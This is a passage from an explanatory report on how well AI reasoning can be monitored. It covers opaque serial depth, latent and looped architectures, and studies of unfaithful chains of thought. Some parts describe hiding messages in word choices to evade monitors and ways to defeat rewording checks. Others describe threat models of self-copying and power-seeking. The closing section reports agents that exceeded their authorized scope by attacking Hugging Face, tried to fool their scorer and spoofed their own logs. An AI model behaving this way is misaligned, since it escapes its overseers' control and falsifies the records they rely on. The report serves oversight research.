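These are capacities, and a model may use much less. Later tokens can also read earlier vectors directly through attention, so the narrow channel matters only for results that must return from the upper layers to the lower ones. The model can pass on only part of the information in those results, which is one reason researchers have tried designs that feed back the vector instead of the word.

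A narrow channel isn't necessarily readable, because a model can learn to reason in new tokens that correspond to no human words but carry as few bits as ordinary ones. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, mention that a narrow channel could also encourage hidden codes, since a model that can pass on only a few bits at a time may gain by packing as much as possible into each token. They were unsure how much weight to give this argument.

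### Opaque serial depth

Layers are a poor unit for comparing designs because engineers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a layer. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a more exact measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of dependent computing steps a model can carry out without passing through readable text.

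To calculate it, the three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, break a network down into a circuit of simple operations on one or two numbers, such as an addition. Operations that can happen at the same time count once. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so the definition uses the shallowest:

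depth(*f*) = the minimum, over circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the length of the longest path through *C*

The circuit must not be unreasonably large compared with the network. Without that limit, almost any computation would look shallow, because a huge table could list the right output for every possible input. In an ordinary language model, the longest path runs from the existing tokens to the next one, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

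Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds for Gemma 3, Google's family of openly available models. The bound is 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, so the larger model has 27 times the parameters but a bound only 2.6 times as high. Longer texts add little to the bound, with a doubling in length adding eight steps in the smallest model.

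They also wrote a program that estimates the bound from a model's code in seconds. It estimated 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, which uses only about 11 billion of them for each token, and 11,268 steps for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. A developer can therefore make a model much larger without giving it more room for silent reasoning.

If a model feeds its vectors back instead of words, it multiplies its opaque depth by the number of steps it takes that way. If it can store unreadable vectors in a permanent memory and build on them later, the size of the network does not limit that depth.

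All of this depends on which parts of the computation count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left that partly to judgement. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed a stricter rule. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, if training has added no new kinds of output, and if nobody has trained the model to treat its tokens as code for something else. They give a rough formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d* numbers per token and a text of *S* tokens:

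depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

For GPT-3, with 96 layers, 12,288 numbers per token and texts of up to 2,048 tokens, this gives 96 × 84, or about 8,100. Sheffield and colleagues put the smallest Gemma model at 1,954, but the two groups' figures aren't comparable because Sheffield and colleagues allow each step to do more.

They found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000 and estimated that, if past trends continue, the depth of standard transformers will double only every three to four years. OpenAI's chief scientist has made the same kind of comparison for GPT-6 Astra. Developers can calculate a model's depth before training starts, so it is useful for deciding whether to build the model.

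The score can mislead in both directions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, scores high largely because of a repeated rescaling procedure that handles 16 numbers at a time and contains nothing learned, so it could not contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. A model whose chain of thought has turned into gibberish during training keeps its low score, because the score depends on where the tokens came from, not on whether anyone can still follow them.

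### What models manage without writing

A model's depth limits how many steps of reasoning it can do without writing them down, and models can fall far short of that limit. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of what may be the simplest two-step question. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of one of these others. The model has to find the match and then look up the year. No model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, was reliably better than guessing among the three years, which would be right a third of the time. Other wordings and answer formats did not change the result.

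The models had plenty of layers for two lookups but had not learned to chain them together. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which models have stored both facts they need but often cannot combine them unless they write out the step in between. It suggests that running the same layers repeatedly could help, because the model would then represent a fact the same way at different depths.

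In practice, a model may need to write its reasoning down well before it reaches the limit set by its number of layers. That helps monitoring, but better training could teach a model to do more reasoning silently without any change to its architecture. The models in the birth-year test were also small by the standards of 2026, so their failures don't show what the leading models can do.

The most useful measurement for overseers would be the length of the longest task a leading model can finish without writing anything, measured by the time a person would need. Gould and colleagues set out to estimate this in *Think Fast* (2026). Sheffield and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet measure precisely what a model can do without writing. A model that fails when it has to answer at once may be unable to do the task, may not be trying hard, or might even be underperforming on purpose. Researchers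 can train it on similar tasks to draw out its full ability, but the training may teach it something it could not do before.

### Having to write and happening to write

Korbak and colleagues argued that a model may write down its reasoning because it needs to or only because it tends to. For example, a program-repair system might cheat by returning the expected answers for five test inputs. If it first writes that the tests cover only those inputs, the note helps an overseer, but cheating this way takes so little thought that the system could probably have done it without the note. A researcher can test this by checking whether the system still cheats when it has to answer without a chain of thought.

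The need to write reasoning down offers more protection if serious harm takes long reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues think much of it does, giving the examples of an AI that secretly sets up copies of itself inside a company and one that behaves well in training to gain power later. An AI might consider many strategies in parallel, but it would eventually have to pick one and work through it step by step. Complexity theory offers some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a standard planning problem, choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. If widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits cannot solve this problem in general.

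A dangerous plan may be easy enough that a model doesn't have to write its reasoning down. For example, a model reviewing code for a bank needs only one word to approve a change it recognises as a security hole. A model can also follow a plan that someone else has already written out in the prompt. Korbak and colleagues expected more opportunities for this kind of harm as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. The need to write reasoning down protects better against a long campaign, in which the model has to react to events and avoid being caught, than against a single bad decision.

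Even when a model has to write its reasoning down, the depth argument shows only that the information is somewhere in the text, and a reader may still miss it. In the pointer example, a model could hide an entry number by choosing between "big" and "large", or "start" and "begin". Each choice carries one bit, so ten choices can identify any of 1,024 entries. The nine intermediate numbers would fit into ninety choices spread over a page of ordinary prose.

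As far as anyone can tell, language models don't do this by default, because they learned to use words by predicting what people write. Emmons and colleagues also found, in *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* (2025), that when a task required written reasoning, models struggled to get past a monitor while still doing the task well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that the written reasoning is interpretable.

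Researchers can look for hidden codes by having a second program reword the reasoning every few steps and letting the model continue from the new version. Rewording would scramble a code based on choices such as "big" or "large", so a model that relied on one should do worse. A small drop does not prove that there was a code, because Sheffield and colleagues report that rewording can also hurt performance by removing expressions of doubt. Steady performance does not fully rule out a code either. If the second program steps in only rarely, the model can finish its hidden reasoning between rewordings and then state the result in plain words, which rewording would preserve. Rewording would also hardly change the average score of a model that used a code only very rarely, for instance to copy its own weights out of the company.

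## How do architectures that reason without text work, and what do they gain?

A model could use a hidden code to carry a little unreadable information through its written tokens. Developers can allow much more unreadable reasoning by changing the architecture, either so that the model reasons without passing through written tokens or so that it takes more steps before writing each one. Researchers have published models of both kinds since late 2024, along with models that mix written and unwritten steps. The reported gains are real, but many of the headline figures come from comparing models that use very different amounts of computation.

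### Feeding the vector back

In an ordinary transformer, the vector from the top layer, called the last hidden state, only serves to pick the next token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, cut out the token. Their method, Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), feeds the last hidden state straight back in. If *h*(*t*, *L*) is the vector at position *t* after the top layer, and *h*(*t*+1, 0) is what enters the bottom layer at the next position, then

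> written step: *h*(*t*+1, 0) = the stored vector of the token picked using *h*(*t*, *L*)
>
> latent step: *h*(*t*+1, 0) = *h*(*t*, *L*)

A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. The model runs a set number of passes in this mode, then a second marker switches it back to producing words for the answer.

Human writing contains no examples of such vectors, so Hao and colleagues started from written solutions and removed the text in stages. For a maths solution with three steps, the model first learns to write all three. In the next stage, two vectors replace the first step, and the model writes the other two. Then four vectors replace the first two steps, and finally six replace all three. Training scores only the remaining words, so the vectors don't have to encode the deleted sentences as long as they help the model produce what comes next.

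Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The tests included GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories (such as "every grimpus is a rorpus"). The number in brackets is how many tokens and latent steps each version generated.

| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% (25) | 77.5% (49) |
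| Answers at once | 16.5% (2) | 76.7% (8) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8) | 97.0% (14) |
| Same stages, but with no vectors in place of the deleted text | 21.6% (2) | 95.5% (8) |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% (8) | 76.1% (14) |

The puzzle score looks like a large gain for latent reasoning, and Hao and colleagues explained it as a kind of search. They made the model return to words after one latent step and measured how likely it was to name each category next. Its probability was spread over four candidates, with 0.33 on the most likely. After two latent steps, it put 0.87 on a category that followed from one of the other three. A written token would have forced the model to commit to one candidate immediately.

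But the version with no latent steps scored 95.5%, so most of the improvement on these puzzles probably came from the training stages. The maths problems give better evidence that the vectors help, since they raised the score from 21.6% to 34.1%. On those problems, Coconut still scored almost nine points lower than the same base model reasoning in words, but it used a third as many steps.

Later methods have narrowed the gap. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared two of them on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. CODI trains one network to solve problems both in words and in vectors, and to reach a similar internal state just before the answer in both cases. SIM-CoT adds a second network that is trained to reconstruct each written step from the matching vector. On GSM8k, CODI scored 55.5% and SIM-CoT 56.1%, compared with 61.9%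 with written steps and 25.5% with no steps. On a set of common-sense questions, both methods beat written reasoning, but a model that answered immediately did better still, so those questions are a poor test of any kind of reasoning.

### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, kept the written token and let the model do more work before choosing it. Two layers first convert the text so far into vectors. A block of four layers then runs again and again, each time taking in its own previous output along with the converted text. Two final layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. This is recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is a looped transformer. Its effective depth is

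> layers before the loop + (looped layers × repetitions) + layers after the loop

If a model has one layer before the loop, two layers in the loop and one layer after the loop, and the loop runs three times, the model performs 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 8 steps with four layers. Geiping and colleagues' model has eight layers, four of them in the loop, and with 32 repetitions it performs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 steps.

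The loop starts from random numbers, and the number of repetitions varied during training around an average of 32. This encourages the block to settle on the same result wherever it starts and lets users choose the number of repetitions later. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and trained on about 800 billion tokens. On GSM8k, with worked examples in the prompt and room to write out its steps, it scored 34.8% with 32 repetitions and 0% with one. The loops were therefore helping a model that also reasoned in text.

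To measure the loop's contribution, Geiping and colleagues trained a second model with the same number of parameters and the same data, but ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens each, the looped model scored 9.0% on the same test and the second model scored 1.8%. The looped model used far more computation, however. The researchers estimate that training it took nearly as much computation per token as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters. The finished looped model performed about as well as OLMo-7B, an open model from 2024, and much worse than OLMo-7B's successor, which had more and better data.

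Nine months later, a group led by ByteDance trained looped models on almost ten times as much text. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) released two sizes of a model called Ouro, both trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Each model runs its whole stack of layers up to four times, for effective depths of up to 96 and 192 layers. After each loop, a small gate estimates whether another is worth running. The smaller model scored about 66% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when it averaged 2.5 loops, and 67.35% when it always ran four.

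Zhu and colleagues compared Ouro with larger ordinary models from the Qwen3 family:

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| GSM8k | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

They described this as a two- to threefold gain in parameter efficiency, which is fair for the memory needed to hold the model. The gain in computation is much less clear, because four loops through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation per token as one pass through an ordinary model with more than 5 billion. Qwen3 was also trained on different data, and nearly five times as much of it, so the scores can't isolate the effect of looping.

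Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of Ouro on worked solutions to make them reasoning models. The larger one beat the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on a set of olympiad problems, 76.4 to 75.3, but lost on a 2025 qualifying exam for the US olympiad, 50.3 to 66.7.

### Gains at equal computation

Looped models have a smaller and narrower advantage over ordinary models when both are trained with the same amount of computation. According to *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), looped models in such comparisons predict text slightly worse and recall fewer facts, but match or outperform ordinary models on reasoning tests.

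Zhu and colleagues found a likely reason in experiments on tiny models. When trained to memorise invented biographies, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so running the layers again did not make room for more facts. The researchers also tested models on arithmetic problems that combined up to 24 operations, without letting them write out any steps. On the longest problems, an ordinary 12-layer model got 34.8% right, while a model with three layers run four times got 92.2% using the same amount of computation. Six layers run twice got only 35.1%, so looping did not help in every arrangement.

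*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports a simple rule for how accuracy grows with effective depth *D*:

accuracy = α log(*D*) + β

where α and β are constants that differ between kinds of task. Each doubling of depth adds the same number of points, so going from 24 steps to 48 helps only as much as going from 4 to 8. On basic reasoning tasks, extra depth from looping helped 1.19 times as much as extra depth from new layers, even though looping adds no parameters.

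Looping therefore seems to help most with multi-step problems, which are also the problems an ordinary model needs its chain of thought to solve. A developer who avoids looping gets a model that is somewhat worse at these problems for the same amount of memory. This loss is part of the monitorability tax, which is what developers give up to keep reasoning readable.

### Mixing written and latent steps

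Several designs from 2026 let one model use both kinds of step. They differ mainly in how the model decides when to write.

In *LaTER* (2026), the model first reasons in vectors, in a series of latent steps, and then writes a shorter chain of thought that draws on them. This works with existing reasoning models even without special training, but using a fixed number of latent steps proved brittle. In a more flexible version, the model starts writing when its uncertainty about the next token crosses a threshold, or when that token would have ended the reasoning.

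Other designs choose between text and latent reasoning at every step. In *TARPO* (2026), a small router reads the hidden state and chooses either a normal token or a blend of the vectors of the most likely tokens. The final answer is always in text. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) bases the choice on the model's confidence. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) trains a similar switch on written solutions in which some steps have been converted to latent ones. But its latent steps feed the hidden state itself back into the model, as Coconut does.

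*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) extends the idea to agents that use tools over many turns. The agent keeps the internal vectors from its text, latent steps and tool results, and builds on them in later turns. The paper claims that people can convert every latent step into readable "pseudo-text". This is one of several attempts to read such states.

*Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a model that still reasons in a sequence of tokens, but the tokens are new ones that don't stand for human words. An overseer can therefore copy the whole chain exactly without knowing what it means.

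In a hybrid architecture, an overseer can read some of the reasoning, but the router decides which steps are written out. Training that rewards the router for correct answers and short solutions doesn't encourage it to write out the steps an overseer most needs to see. A bank's loan model might write out its debt calculation but weigh the applicant's address in a latent step. When the latent steps come first, the model may also have settled on an answer before the written part begins.

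### Where reasoning still has to surface

Looping a model's layers a fixed number of times per token affects oversight less than feeding its hidden state back. In the earlier example, a model with 100 layers has to follow 1,000 links in a table, one link per layer. With ordinary written reasoning, it writes nine intermediate entry numbers. If it runs its layers three times per token, it follows 300 links in each pass and writes three intermediate numbers. The overseer sees fewer checkpoints, but a task of 10,000 links would still produce 33. If the model feeds its hidden state back, it can finish either task without writing any intermediate numbers.

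Three loops at most triple a model's opaque serial depth, however long the model works, while latent feedback lets that depth grow with the length of the reasoning.

| Design | Opaque serial depth | Text that remains | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with written reasoning | One forward pass | The whole chain of thought | Most leading reasoning models |
| Looped transformer | Looped layers × repetitions, plus the layers outside the loop | The whole chain of thought, with more work behind each token | 3.5 billion parameters on 0.8 trillion tokens; 2.6 billion on 7.7 trillion |
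| Coconut and its successors | One forward pass × number of latent steps | The question and answer | Fine-tuned models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer |
| Hybrid | One forward pass × number of latent steps that later steps can build on | The answer and some of the steps | Additions to existing language models |

In a hybrid, a written sentence between two runs of latent steps doesn't necessarily stop hidden information from passing between them, because attention lets later positions read the earlier latent vectors directly. Sheffield and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models that produce text and latent states side by side. The "full-bandwidth transformer", a 2026 design that they consider especially concerning, can carry hidden state forward throughout everything it writes. They also don't count a blend of tokens as readable, because adding several tokens' vectors together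 gives the model a kind of input that ordinary text never contains.

Looping can also leave a model's depth unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a developer could replace a 120-layer model with 60 layers run twice. They think opaque serial depth is a reasonable guide to how much a looped model should worry people. We therefore can't tell much from the fact that a model is looped unless we also know how many layers it has and how many times they are repeated. This applies to GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses repeated layers.

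The limit on a looped model's depth holds only if text alone passes from the end of one token's computation to the start of the next. Two ways of saving resources break that condition.

The first is to reuse the loop's final state. Geiping and colleagues started each token's loop from the previous token's last state instead of from random numbers, which saved one or two repetitions. This also creates a path through vectors that can grow by 128 layers with every token when a four-layer block repeats 32 times. Little of the earlier state may survive, because training had taught the block to reach the same result from any starting point. A developer could train a model to make more use of the earlier state.

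The second concerns memory. A transformer stores vectors from earlier positions in a key-value cache, which attention reads. A looped model normally needs a separate cache for each loop. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could write its output with only the last loop's cache, which cut this memory to a quarter and barely changed the GSM8k score (78.85% instead of 78.92%). But the first loop at each new token then reads results from the final loop at earlier tokens, so the unreadable chain of computation can grow with every token, by three loops (72 layers) in the smaller Ouro. Ouro had not trained with this shortcut, so it probably had not learned to exploit the path. Sheffield and colleagues cite a forum post from September 2026 that raises the same concern. An overseer who wants to rely on a limited number of loops therefore also needs to know how the developer runs the model.

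### What holds these designs back

Looped models have grown faster than models like Coconut largely because they are easier to train. Ordinary training can process every position in a document at once, because the text already contains each next word. A latent step needs the output of the one before it, so Hao and colleagues needed *n* + 1 sequential passes to train on a solution with *n* latent steps. That is manageable for six steps, but written chains of thought can run to thousands of tokens. Looped models still process all positions in parallel, although each repetition adds computation. Geiping and colleagues reduced this extra computation by using only the last eight repetitions to work out how to adjust the weights.

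A separate problem is that the model has no example vectors to imitate. Without the staged removal of text, Coconut scored 14.4% on the maths problems, slightly below a model that did no reasoning. CODI and SIM-CoT give the vectors more guidance, but they take it from written solutions. These methods therefore depend on the legible reasoning they are meant to replace, at least during training. Looped models can learn from ordinary text instead, which Geiping and colleagues presented as one of the design's main advantages.

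Repeating the same layers can also make training unstable. Geiping and colleagues had two failed runs before one worked. In the first, the loop mixed the positions together until the model produced the same vector for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the loop's previous output, so 32 repetitions did no better than one. They fixed this by rescaling the vectors at more points within each layer and cutting the learning rate tenfold. Zhu and colleagues began with eight loops and cut the number to four after the training error jumped suddenly. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) addresses the instability with a gate that favours passing the state along unchanged, so each repetition makes a small correction.

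Stable training doesn't guarantee that more loops will help. The larger Ouro reasoning model scored 76.4% on the olympiad problems with the four loops used in training, but 39.3% with eight. So far, developers can't rely on adding loops to a finished model to get longer silent reasoning. Extra loops also slow the model down, because each one adds another full pass through the shared layers before the next token can appear (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026).

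The 2026 hybrids partly address problems with latent feedback. Hidden states from the top of a network differ from the inputs its bottom layer learned to handle, which *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* identifies as an obstacle to switching between vectors and words. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* combines the hidden state with information about the tokens the model predicts next, and *TARPO* stays close to familiar inputs by blending token vectors. The hybrids also learn when to switch, instead of using the fixed number of latent steps that made earlier versions brittle. Training still requires computing latent steps one after another.

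Reinforcement learning may matter most, because it turned chain-of-thought prompting into today's reasoning models. Zhu and colleagues tried it on Ouro and got no significant improvement. The fast software used to generate practice attempts assumes that every token takes the same number of steps, but Ouro can leave its loop early. Fixing the number of loops at four avoided this problem, but performance still didn't improve significantly. The researchers suspected that such small models had little left to learn from reinforcement learning after so much training on worked solutions. If they are right, larger looped models could still benefit.

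## How much does written reasoning reveal to a monitor?

A legible architecture only helps oversight if a monitor that reads the chain of thought catches misconduct it would miss by watching actions alone. Otherwise a developer could switch to latent reasoning, keep the record of commands and files, and lose no oversight. How much the chain of thought adds will vary from case to case. If a program-repair system hard-codes the expected answers for five test inputs, the cheat is visible in the finished code, so the chain of thought adds little. It might add more when a bank's model rejects someone because of their address, since a monitor can't see that reason in the decision alone.

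In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Baker and colleagues had found the same earlier that year for cheating on programming tasks. Critics of monitoring usually cite experiments in which models did badly at a different task, admitting what influenced their answers.

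### Planted hints

Researchers had noticed the problem before reasoning models existed. *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* names two 2023 studies that much of the later literature cites, one by Turpin and colleagues and one by Lanham and colleagues. Anthropic researchers then tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Others contained information the model shouldn't use, such as an answer supposedly obtained without authorisation.

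Chen and colleagues compared models' answers to the same questions with and without a hint. If a model chose C without the hint and A with it, the hint had probably changed its answer. After correcting for answers that change at random, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

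In another experiment, researchers trained a model by rewarding it for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to follow the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

How often models acknowledge hints depends heavily on the hint and the scoring. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

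The problem also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes give the same answer to two opposite questions and justify it differently each time. For example, a model might argue that river A is longer than river B, then argue that B is longer than A when asked the reverse. Reasoning models were more consistent than older ones but still not entirely faithful.

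In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. It can simply be incomplete, as any short account of a network's computation must be. In some of the models they tested, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the chains that the hint test had flagged. They also found that models mentioned hints much more often when given a larger reasoning budget. These findings are a good reason not to treat the 25% figure as a general measure of honesty. Incompleteness is still a problem for someone monitoring an agent, because the account may omit what the monitor is looking for.

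The hint tests may also be getting less useful, because researchers have nothing to measure when a model ignores the hint. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, a forum post, disputes that the tests are becoming less useful, but it quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used such hints "substantially less frequently" than earlier models.

### Clues that take work to use

Copying the letter A from a hint takes no reasoning, so the hint experiments tested only what models write when a task doesn't require written reasoning.

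METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, built on Anthropic's design in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (Deng and colleagues, August 2025), but included clues that were hard to use. A clue might give a calculation that leads to the answer instead of stating it. The questions were too hard to answer without the clue, so a correct answer showed that the model had used it. According to METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used it.

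Deng and colleagues also set a different standard for success. Anthropic wanted the model to acknowledge the hint, whereas METR asked whether a reader could detect that the model had used the clue. If a model works through the clue's arithmetic line by line and then presents the result as its own solution, the monitor has still detected its use of the clue, even though the model wasn't candid about it.

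The experiment gives the depth argument only limited support, because the models had no particular reason to hide what they were doing and the monitor knew what to look for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cited METR's work in a January 2026 issue brief and concluded that monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning.

### Explaining a decision and giving away misconduct

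The two camps disagree partly because they want different things from the text. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to researchers who treat a chain of thought as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning, 244 did so, and the share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42). A doctor deciding whether to follow a model's advice needs to know which factors produced it. If the text cites a patient's blood pressure when the model was responding to the name of the hospital, the doctor may trust the advice when it is wrong.

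A monitor can detect misconduct even when the written reasoning is partly wrong. The loan model's reasoning misdescribed its debt calculation, for example, but still mentioned the applicant's neighbourhood, which is the kind of evidence the monitor is looking for.

An accurate explanation can also fail to warn a monitor of a problem. An agent cleaning up a customer database might describe the clean-up correctly but leave out that it copied a password. *Lie to Me* describes research that found models whose explanations appear faithful but are hard to monitor because they omit key factors.

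A monitor also gets more than one chance. If misconduct takes ten steps and the agent mentions it with a probability of 25% at each, which was Claude's rate for hints, the chance of at least one mention is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

This assumes the omissions are independent, which they may not be. If a model systematically leaves out a certain kind of fact, as DeepSeek-R1 did with helpful hints, a 2% rate gives only about an 18% chance over the same ten steps. So why a model omits something matters as much as how often it does, but the hint tests measure only how often.

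### A score for monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* tests the monitor's job directly, with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. They are of three kinds:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something that should affect the model's behaviour, such as adding a hint. The monitor has to work out whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, a problem can be solved in more than one way, for instance with a theorem or by trying every case. The monitor has to identify the method the model used.
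- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict whether the finished work has some property, such as a deliberate flaw.

Guan and colleagues score the results with a measure called g-mean². It multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor flags by the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone:

score = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate)

Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and cheats on 20 of them. These invented results show why the measure is more useful than plain accuracy:

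| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged (of 20) | Honest runs left alone (of 80) | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads reasoning and actions | 16 | 72 | 88% | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |
| Reads actions only | 8 | 76 | 84% | 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 |
| Flags half the runs at random | 10 | 40 | 50% | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 80 | 80% | 0 × 1 = 0 |

The monitor that reads the reasoning is only four points more accurate than the one that doesn't, and even a monitor that never flags anything has respectable accuracy. The g-mean² score separates them clearly, because a monitor that misses most of the cheating scores low even if it is right about honest runs.

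Guan and colleagues found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, which fits the idea that a model leaves more evidence in text when it does more of its work there. Developers can therefore gain some monitorability by using more compute for longer reasoning, even with a smaller model. Anthropic's finding that chains omitting a hint were longer is compatible with this, because Chen and colleagues sorted a model's chains by whether they mentioned the hint, while Guan and colleagues looked at what happens when a model reasons for longer. Neither result shows that any particular long chain is complete.

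A weak model monitoring a stronger one also did better when it could reason for longer before judging, and the extra reasoning helped more when it could see the stronger model's chain of thought. Guan and colleagues improved monitoring further by asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies.

This is the most direct experimental evidence that written reasoning helps oversight. It comes from ordinary reasoning models in environments that researchers designed and for which they knew the right answers. OpenAI's agents provided a much messier case in the summer of 2026.

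### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. Many of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI reported in August that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

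Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found a way to leave messages in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

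Logs of commands and network traffic could show the break-in, and the reasoning helped answer questions that the logs left open, such as motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves. They didn't submit them because they believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in an unintended way. Most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Without the reasoning, downloading private datasets from a site that might hold the test's solutions would have looked like an attempt to steal the answers.

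Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. According to the classifications, 97 were seeking information about the scorer, and this was the main motive of about 60. About 30 were mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators hadn't had time to check these classifications in detail.

The reasoning also showed that agents often knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Someone who saw only the commands might have thought the agents had misunderstood their instructions. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human or reporting the activity externally,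 but none did so. A log of their commands alone would not distinguish them from agents that never considered it.

Written reasoning had its clearest advantage over an action log in revealing concealment. At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some found a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts contained these spoofed commands. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent's next thought was that the spoof had worked. The agents had to take visible steps to set this up, so a monitor that saw only actions could also have noticed it. But a separate record of an agent's reasoning becomes more valuable once the agent can falsify its action log.

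OpenAI also found that the models were "highly explicit" about these attempts in their chains of thought. It reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts they received. They saw only small, obvious tests of the technique, though they couldn't rule out subtler uses.

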